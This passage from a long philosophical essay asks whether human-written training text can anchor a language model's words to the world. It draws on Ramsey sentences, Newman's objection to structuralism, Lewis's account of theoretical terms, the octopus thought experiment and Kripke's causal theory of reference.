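# Human-written text as the observational anchor for a language model's knowledge

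## What do observation terms do in a Ramsey sentence?

A Ramsey sentence restates a theory without the theory's own technical words. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, described the device in his 1929 essay "Theories". To construct one, you keep the words that people understand without the theory's help, replace each of the others with a variable, and write "there is something such that" in front, once for each variable. A theory of electrons becomes the claim that there are things of some kind that behave as electrons are supposed to behave. In the usual version, the words that stay are *observation terms*, such as "wet" or "red", which people can tell whether to apply by looking or touching. The words replaced by variables are *theoretical terms*, which get their meaning from their place in the theory.

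Philosophers of science have long used Ramsey sentences to ask how much a successful theory entitles us to believe about things nobody can observe. A similar question now arises for large language models. They learn mostly from text, and from text they learn how words go with other words. Critics doubt that this amounts to knowing anything about what the words stand for. A natural reply is that people wrote the text, and when they wrote "wet" they were talking about wet things. If so, the words of human writers might do for a model's knowledge what observation terms do for a Ramsey sentence. They would serve as *anchors*, words whose reference does not depend on the model's own theory of the world and which therefore limit what the rest of that theory can be about. To judge this reply, we need to know exactly what observation terms do, and we can find out using a theory with only three words.

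### A theory in three words

Suppose somebody proposes that whatever glows has a property X, and that whatever has X repels. Anyone can see whether a thing glows and feel whether it repels. "X" is the theoretical term, and these two claims are all that anyone has to go on in working out what it means. In symbols, with $G$ for "glows" and $R$ for "repels", the theory is

$$\forall x\,(Gx \to Xx) \;\wedge\; \forall x\,(Xx \to Rx)$$

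and its Ramsey sentence is

$$\exists X\,[\,\forall x\,(Gx \to Xx) \;\wedge\; \forall x\,(Xx \to Rx)\,].$$

In English, the sentence means that there is an X such that whatever glows has X and whatever has X repels. Logicians normally let X stand for any set of things, however arbitrary.

The Ramsey sentence is true exactly when every glowing thing repels. If the sentence is true, every glowing thing has X and therefore repels. Conversely, if every glowing thing repels, we can take X to be the set of glowing things. Everything that glows is in that set, and everything in the set repels, so the Ramsey sentence is true. Anyone can check whether every glowing thing repels without having heard of X.

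The Ramsey sentence leaves open what X is. Take a domain (the collection of things under discussion) of five objects, where *a* and *b* glow, *a*, *b* and *c* repel, and *d* and *e* do neither. Five objects form 32 different sets. X must include *a* and *b*, because they glow, and exclude *d* and *e*, because they do not repel. It may or may not include *c*. So two sets can serve as X, {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*}. Philosophers call each of these a *realizer*, meaning something that plays the role the theory lays down for X. The words "glows" and "repels" rule out the other thirty sets. They also make the theory refutable, since a single glowing thing that does not repel would make the Ramsey sentence false.

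### What happens when no word keeps its meaning

Both effects disappear if we also replace "glows" and "repels" with variables. We first add to the theory the claims that something glows and that something does not repel, because otherwise the empty set could be the value of every variable and the resulting sentence would be true of any domain. With Y for "glows" and Z for "repels", the sentence becomes: there are properties Y, X and Z such that whatever has Y has X, whatever has X has Z, something has Y, and something lacks Z.

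Any domain of two or more things makes this sentence true. Choose one thing and let Y, X and Z each be the set that contains only it. Then whatever has Y has X, whatever has X has Z, the chosen thing has Y, and everything else lacks Z. A domain of one thing fails because that thing would have to both have Z and lack it. The sentence is therefore equivalent to "there are at least two things", and the numbers 6 and 7 are enough to make it true. A physicist who passed on only this sentence would convey nothing about the link between glowing and repelling.

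Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, raised this objection against Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people are directly aware of their own percepts but can know only the structure of the unperceived causes of those percepts. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared such knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture. He defined two systems as having the same structure if one can pair off their members so that a relation holds between members of one system exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. For example, a drawing with a dot for each person in a group, and lines joining the dots of people who know each other, has the same structure as the group, although dots and people have little else in common.

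The problem lies in claiming only that *some* relation gives the world a structure W. "Any collection of things can be organised so as to have the structure W", Newman wrote, so long as there are enough of them. We can make a drawing that has structure W and as many dots as there are things in the world, pair each dot with a thing in any way we like, and define a relation that holds between two things when a line joins their dots. Someone who knows only the world's structure therefore knows only how many things there are. The logician Jeffrey Ketland gives a modern example in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*. A physicist might hold that Minkowski spacetime, the four-dimensional geometry of special relativity, "represents" the world. If that means only that some relations among the world's things have this structure, it means that there are at least as many things as there are real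 numbers.

One could object that such a relation is fake because it is only a list of pairs, and that Russell was talking about real relations. Newman anticipated this objection. He imagined four objects and a relation, defined only by a list, that links the first object to each of the others. If the first object is named with a Latin letter and the other three with Greek letters, "has a name from a different alphabet" is a genuine relation that produces the same structure. The defender can allow only *important* relations, but would then have to treat importance as a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which Newman thought absurd. Some eighty years later, Ketland still sees no other option for someone who relies on structure alone. They have to assume that nature has its own natural kinds and that the variables range only over natural relations, and they have to accept the notion of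 naturalness from the start without explaining it.

Newman's own repair was to assume that people know directly what it is for two events to be next to each other in space and time. The claim that the world has structure W *with respect to that relation* might then well be false, so learning that it is true is learning something. The toy theory shows how much difference such a repair can make. With all three words turned into variables, 570 choices of Y, X and Z from the five-object domain make the sentence true. Giving "repels" its ordinary meaning back leaves 19, and the sentence becomes equivalent to the claim that some things repel and some do not, which is weak but is at least about repelling. The link between glowing and repelling returns only when "glows" gets its meaning back too, which leaves two choices.

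In a letter to Newman on 24 April 1928, Russell admitted that his statements about structure were "either false or trivial" and that he was "somewhat ashamed" at not having noticed it. He said he had never really intended to claim that we know only structure. He had always assumed that perceived and unperceived events are continuous in space and time, and that we can perceive one relation between events, their overlapping in a common region. This position was close to Newman's repair, but Russell said he had not had time to work out how far it answered Newman's objection.

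Historians disagree about how much Russell conceded in the letter. Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, takes it as agreement and notes that Russell never published a reply. He also finds the repair in *Human Knowledge* (1948), where Russell, without naming Newman, says that a claim about the geometry of space-time has real empirical content only if the ordering relation comes from experience. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, thinks that Russell conceded very little. On his reading, Russell was embarrassed about a narrower point, that a finite number of events fixes the structure of a well-ordered series, and a "not" is missing from the letter. Landini grants that the typescript, which Russell corrected by hand, shows no sign of the missing word. But even on this reading, Russell relies on a piece of empirical knowledge besides structure,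 namely that different percepts have different causes.

### Theories that keep their observation terms

Most philosophers who have defended Ramsey sentences, from Rudolf Carnap onward, replace only the theoretical terms with variables and keep the observation terms. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that Newman's objection still applies to the resulting sentences, and Ketland made the argument precise in a 2004 paper.

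In a slightly richer theory, for example, some stones glow, every glowing stone contains an X-particle, and any stone containing an X-particle repels. "Glows" and "repels" are observational predicates because they apply to stones, which are observable, while "X-particle" is theoretical because it applies only to unobservable things. Ketland calls "contains" a mixed predicate because it relates a stone to a particle. His 2004 version of the Ramsey sentence keeps the observational predicates and replaces the mixed and theoretical ones with variables.

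His theorem concerns *models* of the theory, where a model is any collection of things, with sets and relations assigned to the theory's predicates, that makes the theory come out true. *Ramsey sentence theorem (two-sorted)*, a post on the logic blog M-Phi, sets out the result. The Ramsey sentence is true if and only if there is a structure that meets these conditions:

- it is a model of the theory;
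- it has exactly as many unobservable things as the world has;
- its observable part has the same structure as the observable part of the world, with the observation terms applying to matching things.

The proof uses the same method as Newman's construction. Given such a model, we pair its observable things with the real ones in the way that preserves "glows" and "repels", and pair its unobservable things with the real ones in any way. We then use this pairing to carry the model's remaining relations over to the real things. These relations satisfy the theory, so the Ramsey sentence is true. Conversely, if the Ramsey sentence is true, the world itself, together with whatever relations make it true, is such a model.

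For the stones, this means that the Ramsey sentence is true as long as every glowing stone repels and there is at least one unobservable thing, which can be anywhere. If we treat that thing as the only X-particle and let the relation that replaces "contains" hold between each glowing stone and it, every clause of the theory is satisfied. The Ramsey sentence keeps everything the theory implied about glowing and repelling, but it reduces what the theory seemed to add about the insides of stones to a claim about how many unobservable things exist. Ketland calls the result "physics without physics".

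Demopoulos and Friedman had put the condition a little differently, as the truth of all the theory's observational consequences (plus the right number of things), but this does not quite guarantee that the Ramsey sentence is true. Ketland gives a counterexample from Johan van Benthem, in which the observable objects form an endless row. According to the theory, something in the row is T, the first object is not T, and the object after a non-T object is never T. All the theory's consequences in observational words are true, yet no set of objects in the row meets the theory's conditions on T. Ketland also proves that true observational consequences do suffice when the domain is finite.

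A more serious dispute concerns the mixed predicates. Pierre Cruse objected in 2005 that a word like "contains" should keep its ordinary meaning too. The Ramsey sentence for the stones would then be true only if each glowing stone really contains some particle that no non-repelling stone contains, so it could be false even if every observation turned out as the theory predicts. Ketland replies that Cruse's proposal achieves little, because claims about relations purely among unobservable things still reduce to claims about how many such things there are. He is right about those relations, but a claim about which particles a stone contains is also about the unobservable world, and it was probably the main claim for a believer in X-particles.

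Ordinary usage also supports Cruse. English uses the same phrase, "part of", to say that a thumb is part of a hand, that blood cells are part of the thumb, and that molecules are part of the blood cells. To keep observation terms strictly observational, the 2004 framework has to split this phrase into three unrelated predicates, depending on whether anyone can see the things it relates. Ketland himself counts this as an objection to dividing words into observational and theoretical.

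### Old words in place of observational ones

The philosopher David Lewis had dropped that division years earlier. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he said that he knew of no special part of language set aside for reporting observations. He instead divided a theory's words into those that are new when somebody proposes it and those that are old. An *old term* is any word that people understood before the theory, however they came to understand it and whether or not they could analyse it. Examples are "part of", "bigger than", "because" and, for somebody who proposes a theory of semiconductors today, "electron". Lewis called such words "O-terms", and in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) he warned that the O does not stand for "observational".

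The later paper illustrates the idea with a detective who tells a long story about a crime, using the names X, Y and Z without explaining whom they refer to. The listeners already understand the rest of the words in the story, so they can work out who X must be from what X did and to whom.

Lewis turned this into a rule for what a new term names. We replace the new terms with variables, keep the ordinary interpretation of every old term, and look for things in the world that satisfy the result. If exactly one set of things does, the new terms name those things. If none does, they name nothing, which is rightly the case for "phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning bodies gave off. (Lewis allowed that a near miss might count, if it was close enough.) If several rival sets satisfy the theory, the new terms again name nothing. Carnap had proposed that in this case the terms name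 one of the sets, though nothing settles which. Lewis thought this conceded too much to people who regard a theory as a mere calculating device.

By Lewis's rule, "X" in the original toy theory names nothing, because both {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*} satisfy the theory. Adding the claim that something with X does not glow leaves only {*a*, *b*, *c*}, so "X" gets a reference from old words alone. This depends on the facts as much as on the theory. If *d* had also repelled, three sets would have satisfied the strengthened theory and "X" would again have named nothing. Lewis accepted this, claiming only that scientists can reasonably hope for a theory that has one realization in fact. Beth's theorem in logic concerns the stronger demand that the old words settle the new one in every model. Strengthening a theory reduces the risk that it has several realizations but increases the risk that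 it has none.

John Winnie published a proof in 1967 that no scientific theory can have a unique realization. Lewis accepted the proof but denied that it undermined his own view. Winnie's alternative realizations let a term such as "bigger than" change what it applies to among unobservable things, as long as it still applies to the same observable ones. Lewis saw no reason to allow this. He argued that science is full of terms that apply to both observable and unobservable things, and that they mean the same in both cases. He conceded that anyone who relied on a purely observational vocabulary might well have trouble with multiple realizations.

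So Lewis's version can resist Demopoulos and Friedman's objection to the extent that the old words already refer to things people can't observe. But it then depends entirely on the old words, and his rule takes their reference for granted. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, acknowledge that anyone who defines terms this way must explain how the old ones got their reference. The explanation can't be that *every* word refers to whatever would make people's assertions true, because then the whole language would be in the position of Y, X and Z, and assertions would be true far too easily. Lewis agreed, and by the 1980s he was appealing to natural properties to supply the missing constraint, much as Ketland's structuralist has to. Butterfield and Gomes cannot believe in natural properties of the kind he needed, and they leave open what else could supply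 the constraint. The blog post *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms* makes a similar point with a tiny vocabulary that includes "it's raining", "hungry" and "not". One could still ask how those few words get their meaning, and the answer would have to come from how people use them.

### The words a language model starts with

People come to the word "glows" with eyes, and among other people who point at things. A language model comes to it by another route. Before training begins, software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives each distinct token a number. A vocabulary usually has somewhere between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand of them. The model itself is a network of adjustable numerical parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens and puts out a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as a prediction of which one comes next.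 A training algorithm compares the prediction with the token that does come next in the text, and changes the parameters slightly so that this token would have had a higher probability. Over the whole text the aim is to make the quantity

$$-\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

as small as possible, where $t_i$ is the token at position *i* and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it on the basis of the tokens before it. For current models the text runs to trillions of tokens. Developers afterwards train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, and many models also take in images or sound. Prediction of text is the simplest case and the one that raises the problem most sharply.

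The numbers that stand for the tokens are arbitrary. If an engineer swapped the numbers for "glows" and "teaspoon" throughout the training text before training, nothing would go differently, apart from chance differences due to the parameters' random starting values. Training depends on which numbers appear near which others. A model that has seen enough of the toy theory's literature will give "repels" a high probability after "whatever glows also", and it would do the same with any other pair of numbers that occurred in the same pattern.

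Described like that, the model's words look like the variables Y, X and Z, and Newman's objection, which Szangolies has applied to language models, would hold of them in its total form. But the description leaves out that the pattern came from people who had seen things glow and used the word for those things. For them, "glows" was an old word, in Lewis's sense, long before anyone gave it a number. This leaves open whether it is also an old word for the model, and which of the model's words, if any, have a reference that the model's own theory of the world does not have to supply.

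## What could a model learn from text if no word were anchored?

Jochen Szangolies, a physicist who also writes on the philosophy of mind, argued in 2026 that a language model has no anchored words. It gets only tokens and their arrangement. It can learn a structure from the arrangement, perhaps a very intricate one, but Newman's objection to Russell still applies, and the model knows little about the world beyond the fact that the world contains enough things for the structure to fit.

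### Ajax, Betty and Chad

Szangolies illustrates the point with the philosopher Tim Button's example of a small language with the names "Ajax", "Betty" and "Chad" and the phrase "is a cat". Suppose Ajax and Betty are cats and Chad is a dog. Suppose also that the language has the word "chases", and that Chad chases Ajax but no one else chases anyone.

We can now shift the reference of every name by one, so that "Ajax" stands for Betty, "Betty" for Chad and "Chad" for Ajax. This change alone would make "Betty is a cat" false, because "Betty" would refer to Chad, who is a dog. So we also change what the other words apply to. "Is a cat" used to apply to the things called "Ajax" and "Betty", and we let it apply to whatever those names stand for now.

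| Expression | Ordinary reference | Reference after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| "Ajax" | Ajax | Betty |
| "Betty" | Betty | Chad |
| "Chad" | Chad | Ajax |
| "is a cat" | Ajax and Betty | Betty and Chad |
| "chases" | Chad chases Ajax | holds from Ajax to Betty |

Every true sentence stays true and every false one stays false, so it makes no difference if some of the text is wrong. "Betty is a cat" now means that Chad is one of Betty and Chad, which is true. "Some cat is not chased" was true because of Betty and is now true because of Chad. But "is a cat" now applies to Chad, who is a dog, and not to Ajax, who is a cat.

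There are six ways to assign three names to three animals, and four of them change what "is a cat" applies to. In a larger world of a hundred things, ten of them cats, only about one assignment in 17 trillion leaves "is a cat" applying to the cats.

Real text is richer than this, but the extra detail helps fix what words refer to only if some of those words keep their meanings. "Cats purr" and "dogs bark" can stay true under the new labels if "purr" and "bark" are reassigned along with "cats" and "dogs". Even the sentence "'cat' refers to cats" doesn't help, because "refers to" can be reassigned too. Some philosophers nevertheless hold that a match of structure can ground representation, and Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explores what that would take for a model trained only on text.

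Hilary Putnam used relabellings of this kind in the early 1980s to raise a problem about human language, but few people have concluded that cat owners don't know what "cat" refers to. The example shows that the truth of sentences does not settle what their words are about. To draw a conclusion about language models from this, Szangolies must also assume that nothing outside the text's structure helps to fix what its words are about. That assumption seems false for a cat owner, since there were cats around when she learned the word.

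During training, a text-only model takes in nothing beyond the text's structure. This claim is easy to confuse with the stronger premise that nothing outside that structure bears on what the words are about. The premise follows only if what a word is about depends entirely on the information available to its user.

### Text as marks

One could object to Szangolies that a model does have observations, namely the tokens of its corpus. On one reading, this means that the model observes marks. Its data are then facts about which token follows which, and it posits the world that people wrote about to explain them, as a chemist posits molecules. A blog essay, *Language Models and Meaning*, imagines a person in this position, who has to learn an unknown language purely by guessing the next word. However fluent she became, she would not know whether she was asking a question, greeting somebody or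 agreeing to a contract.

Suppose the corpus is a diary of a thousand lines, each of which reads either "rain umbrella" or "sun hat". A model that has learned the diary always correctly predicts "umbrella" after "rain" and "hat" after "sun". Suppose it does this using a theory that each line comes from a different day and that there are two kinds of day, one that produces "rain umbrella" and one that produces "sun hat".

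The observable things here are the marks on the page, and the observation terms are phrases such as "is an occurrence of 'rain'" and "comes just before". "Day", "produces" and the names of the two kinds are theoretical, so the Ramsey sentence replaces them with variables. Ketland's theorem implies that the Ramsey sentence is true as long as the diary matches the theory's predictions and there are enough things outside the diary to stand in for the days. For example, a thousand teaspoons would be enough. We can pair each teaspoon with a line, put the teaspoons for "rain" lines in one set and the others in a second set, and use the list of pairs as the relation that replaces "produces". The theory predicts the diary perfectly, but all it adds about the world beyond the diary is that at least a thousand things exist there.

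In a real corpus, "umbrella" might follow "rain" only nine times in ten. This makes little difference, because the frequency is still a fact about the marks, and the same numbers could describe teaspoons as well as days.

So a model that observes marks has some words with a fixed reference, but those words refer to marks. The predicate "is an occurrence of 'rain'" constrains what the model's theory can imply about the diary, but not about the weather. The model can know a lot about text this way, and text is part of the world, but that isn't what people mean when they ask whether a model knows that rain is wet.

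### Text as reports

It could also mean that the tokens are reports. Somebody looked out of the window, saw rain and wrote "rain". On this reading the word enters the model's theory already meaning rain, as an old term in Lewis's sense, and so anchors the theory to the weather. The Ramsey sentence keeps "rain", "sun", "umbrella" and "hat" with their ordinary meanings and replaces only the names of the two kinds of day. The resulting claim is that there are two kinds of day such that on the first it rains and the diarist takes an umbrella, and on the second the sun shines and the diarist wears a hat. Teaspoons can't make that true, and a wet day on which the diarist went out without an umbrella would make it false, whatever the diarist wrote.

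Reports still differ from observations, because an observation term normally comes with both a fixed meaning and a way of telling whether it applies. The model gets only the meaning from a report and never observes for itself whether it rained. Lewis required only that his old terms have fixed meanings, so reports are enough for an anchor, but they make the model's evidence a kind of testimony. Some of it is false, as when a diarist lies, or fictional, as when a novelist invents a storm. A false report of rain is still about rain, so errors in the corpus affect whether what a model learns is true more than they affect what it is about.

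Adding more text can't turn marks into reports. A dictionary entry for "rain" is another string of marks, and like any other text, it keeps the same pattern when its words are relabelled. Stevan Harnad made a similar point in 1990 with what he called the grounding problem. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain it in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a learner who has only a dictionary goes in a circle from one set of symbols to another without reaching the things they stand for.

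The theory lacks a link between marks and things that is not itself one of the variables. Suppose "was written because of" kept its ordinary meaning, and the theory included the claim that the diarist wrote "rain" because of something of the first kind. That would rule out the teaspoons, since no diarist wrote "rain" because of a teaspoon. This is Cruse's point about mixed predicates again. But a model that observes only marks is no more entitled to the ordinary meaning of "because of" than to that of "rain". The link has to come from how the corpus came about, from writers who got wet and used the word for what was falling on them. That fact is outside the text's structure, and on Szangolies's premise such facts don't count.

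### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument for treating a model's text as mere marks predates Szangolies's. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth, and meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent someone can use it to evoke. In their account, that intent is about something outside language, and understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it.

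"Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

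This works for small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends a reply B often used, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that she alone gives the reply its meaning. They expect the octopus to give itself away when, finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon.

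The story combines the claim that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to with the claim that this ignorance will eventually show in what it writes. The Ajax example supports the first claim but counts against the second. If relabelling leaves every true sentence true, a system could have no idea which things are coconuts and still write only correct sentences about them. It would fail only when somebody put a coconut and a mango in front of it and asked which was which.

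Later evidence also counts against the second claim. When Bender and Koller gave A's plea about the bear to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2026, Millière and Buckner wrote that language models reliably pass short controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. This does not strictly refute Bender and Koller, because their argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text, and chatbots are also trained on people's preferences. But their reason for expecting failure was weak. They argued that because people always have new things to say, the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". That follows only if the octopus can't generalise from the messages it has seen to new ones.

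Bender and Koller handled another case better, that of some translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. They admitted that if such systems ever matched those that learn from translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggested it would then show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Szangolies could say the same, since a program might line up two texts by their shared pattern without linking either to anything else.

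### What a learner could get from assertions

Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on all the Java code published on GitHub, but with no record of what any program does when it runs. They argued that it could not learn to run a program. Colleagues pointed out that programmers put tests in their code. A line such as "assert x == 3" states that x should equal 3 at that point, and programmers mostly write such lines expecting them to be true. Bender and Koller accepted this, but replied that the learner's developers would have to equip it to recognise and interpret tests, that is, to treat some of the marks as reports.

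Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much such tests could teach even under ideal conditions. In their setup, the learner can name any two expressions and a context (the code around them), and an oracle correctly reports whether the two have the same value there. After finitely many questions, the learner must give each expression a representation. A second procedure, without access to the oracle, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions are equal in a given context. If it is always correct, the learner has *emulated* the language.

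The first theorem is a positive result for languages in which each expression has the same value in every context that allows it, as in plain arithmetic. The learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and check whether each one equals the target expression. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position in the order to represent the target. "2+6" and "8" therefore get the same number, while "2+5" gets a different one.

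Their second theorem is a negative result about languages in which an expression's value can change with context. For example, a program might test whether a number *n* is smaller than a secret number *M*, which may be infinite. A learner that has asked about every *n* up to a million, and has always received the answer "yes", cannot tell whether *M* is infinite or 1,000,001. It gives the same representation in both cases, so it is wrong about larger numbers in one of them, and no finite set of questions avoids this.

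Merrill and colleagues thought the second theorem strengthened Bender and Koller's case, but made clear that they had proved nothing about natural languages. But the result seems to have little to do with the learner's lack of contact with the world. A learner that could run the programs, but only finitely many of them before settling on its representations, would also be stuck, because finitely many cases don't establish a general rule. The theorem also allows no errors and puts no limit on the size of *n*. Merrill and colleagues point out that with a limit, the learner can find where *M* lies by repeatedly halving the range, which takes only a few questions.

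In the positive theorem, the learner ends up with the same number for "2+6" and "8", but nothing makes that number stand for eight. Its copy of the language's values is correct only up to isomorphism, that is, up to relabelling. The paper grants that if understanding means knowing which objects in the world an expression picks out, an ungrounded system can't have it. Even with a perfect oracle about sameness of value, the learner still can't tell what the expressions refer to, as in the Ajax example.

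### Entailment from probabilities

A corpus contains only sentences that people chose to write, and no oracle. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) asked what a model could learn from those choices alone if it knew the exact probability of every text. They focused on entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible world where the first is true.

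They began with very simple writers, who pick at random from the sentences they believe, each with equal probability. For such writers a sentence *x* entails a sentence *y* exactly when

$$p(xy) = p(xx),$$

so that after writing *x* they are as likely to go on with *y* as to repeat *x*.

A small case shows why. Suppose that John has none, one, two or three cats, and that equal numbers of writers believe each. They can write "John has at least one cat", write "John has at least two cats", or stop. Writers who believe in two or three cats have three options at each step, those who believe in one cat have two, and those who believe in none can only stop. The probability of writing "at least two" and then "at least one" is

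$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac19+\tfrac19\right)=\tfrac1{18},$$

and the probability of writing "at least two" twice is the same, so the first sentence entails the second. In the other direction the two probabilities differ. "At least one" followed by "at least two" again has probability 1/18, or 8/144, but "at least one" twice has probability 17/144, because writers who believe in a single cat can produce it too.

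Real writers also try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed. For writers who balance these two aims in a particular way, Merrill and colleagues derived a second test. With \$ for the end of the text, *x* entails *y* exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}.$$

This means *y* is as redundant after *x* as after itself. An erratum later corrected the "exactly when", because the test can also be positive when *y* very nearly contradicts *x*.

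Both results assume perfect knowledge of the probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimated that applying the test to four-word sentences by counting would require about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence absent from its training data, but they doubted that current models' estimates were accurate enough for the test, partly because it depends on the probability of saying the same thing twice, which writers rarely do.

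Two years later, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to GPT-2, several Llama models and others, using sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The scores separated entailment from non-entailment well above chance, and generally did so better for models that were better at predicting text. But the direction was the opposite of what the theory predicted. Entailed sentences were *more* likely to follow than the theory allowed, except in a few constructions such as those with "and" and "or".

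The probable reason is that people repeat themselves. In six kinds of text, between about 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed from the five before them, but the theory predicts at most a few in 100,000. Of the examples Merrill and colleagues examined, 44% were repetitions and 36% were summaries or conclusions. They could not rule out that the models were misjudging the probabilities.

Someone with labelled examples can see that the test runs backwards and easily reverse it. A system that has only the text lacks those labels, so to infer entailment from its probabilities it would need information about how writers behave, including how often they repeat themselves. These results don't show that it could get this information from the text.

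*Language Models and Meaning* claims that a model can't tell "A scalpel is a surgical instrument", which is true because of what the words mean, from "A scalpel is sharp", which is true because of what scalpels are like. The 2022 theorems suggest that an ideal model could, given the right account of the people who wrote its text. Being a scalpel entails being an instrument but doesn't entail being sharp, and the difference should show in what people write, for instance when they complain of a blunt scalpel. So a model might learn from text much of what *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) calls inferential semantics, as opposed to referential semantics.

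But changing what the words refer to can leave the entailments between sentences unchanged. The probabilities in the example of John's cats would be the same if the sentences were about teaspoons in a drawer, with equal numbers of writers believing that there were none, one, two or three, because the calculation doesn't use the fact that a cat is an animal. The theorems treat the probability of a text as an average over the states of the world that its writers might believe in. If we swap those states, and change how common each belief is and which sentences each state makes true to match, the probability of every text stays the same. Someone who already knew how common each belief was could rule out some of the swaps, but the text alone is not enough to do so.

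### Readers who have only words

Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) found no definitive reason to think that future models could not understand language, and no assurance that they would, in *Philosophy of understanding*, which appeared the year after the octopus thought experiment. The debate is still open, and each side has a reply that the other finds hard to answer.

One can object to Szangolies by pointing to ordinary readers. Everything a living historian knows about Julius Caesar comes from texts or from people who relied on texts. If having only words leaves a model with bare structure, it seems the same should be true of her. Yet she obviously knows more about ancient Rome than the number of things it contained.

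Szangolies answers this well. The historian learned the words "river", "army" and "knife" among actual rivers, armies and knives, and she understands what she reads about Caesar in terms of them. She is like the people who listen to Lewis's detective and work out who X is from words they already know. But a model that observes only marks starts with no words for anything else.

But this answer does not explain everything she can do. Many people know only that Caesar was a Roman general who died violently, which is true of many others, and some of what people believe about him is false, yet they can still talk about him. Millière and Buckner note that on Saul Kripke's account of names, a chain of earlier speakers connects these people to Caesar himself, so their own beliefs need not single him out. The same chain extends into the training corpus. If it can anchor "Caesar" for someone who knows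 almost nothing about him, then something outside the text's structure does matter, which casts doubt on Szangolies's premise. Some philosophers would resist extending this account to models. For example, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that literal meaning requires intentions of a kind that models can't plausibly have.

The harder objection to treating tokens as reports extends the Ajax example to a whole planet, where people have written exactly the same text as ours but about different things. A model trained on their corpus from the same random starting values would have exactly the same parameters as one trained on ours. A defender of anchors can accept this and still say that the two models' words refer to different things, because the writers' words did. But the defender then has to explain how this difference in reference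 could affect what the models know, given that the models are identical.

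## Can a model's words inherit the reference that human writers gave them?

A word in a model's output has *inherited reference* if it refers to what it does because of how people used it in the training text. Anyone who thinks two identical models can refer to different things with the same word, because they learned it from different writers, is relying on this idea. Philosophers worked it out in the 1970s to explain how people can talk about things they know almost nothing about, and some of those who apply it to language models think the same explanation works for models.

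### How Luke can talk about Peano

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) illustrates the idea with a logic student called Luke. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, according to which Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. When Luke texts a friend "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", he refers to Peano and says something false about him.

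This is awkward for the view, usually credited to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Luke's only description fits Gödel, so the view implies that his "Peano" refers to Gödel and that his text is true. Crediting Luke with the description "the man whose contemporaries called him 'Peano'" doesn't help, because he would still be talking about Peano even if both men's contemporaries had called them "Georg Kreisel" and the names we know had come later.

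Saul Kripke's alternative in *Naming and Necessity* has two parts, which Koch calls reference-fixing and reference-transmission in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*. First, somebody fixes what the name refers to, typically by giving it to someone who is present. Other people then pick up the name and pass it on, and each of them refers to the same person as the speaker they got it from. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because he got the name through a chain of uses that began with Peano himself. Luke doesn't need to know anything about this chain, and he is wrong about it, since he thinks it leads back to whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

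Words for kinds of thing can work in the same way. Kripke suggested that people fix what "gold" refers to with a sample, so that gold is whatever substance all or nearly all the items in it are made of. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about "water" by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, which nobody could tell from H₂O without a laboratory. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids people had been using it for.

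Putnam also drew attention to *deference*, which is using a word while intending it to mean what others in the community mean by it. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "That's a beech", she is wrong, because she intends "beech" to mean whatever trees the experts call beeches.

### Ants, Luke and a language model

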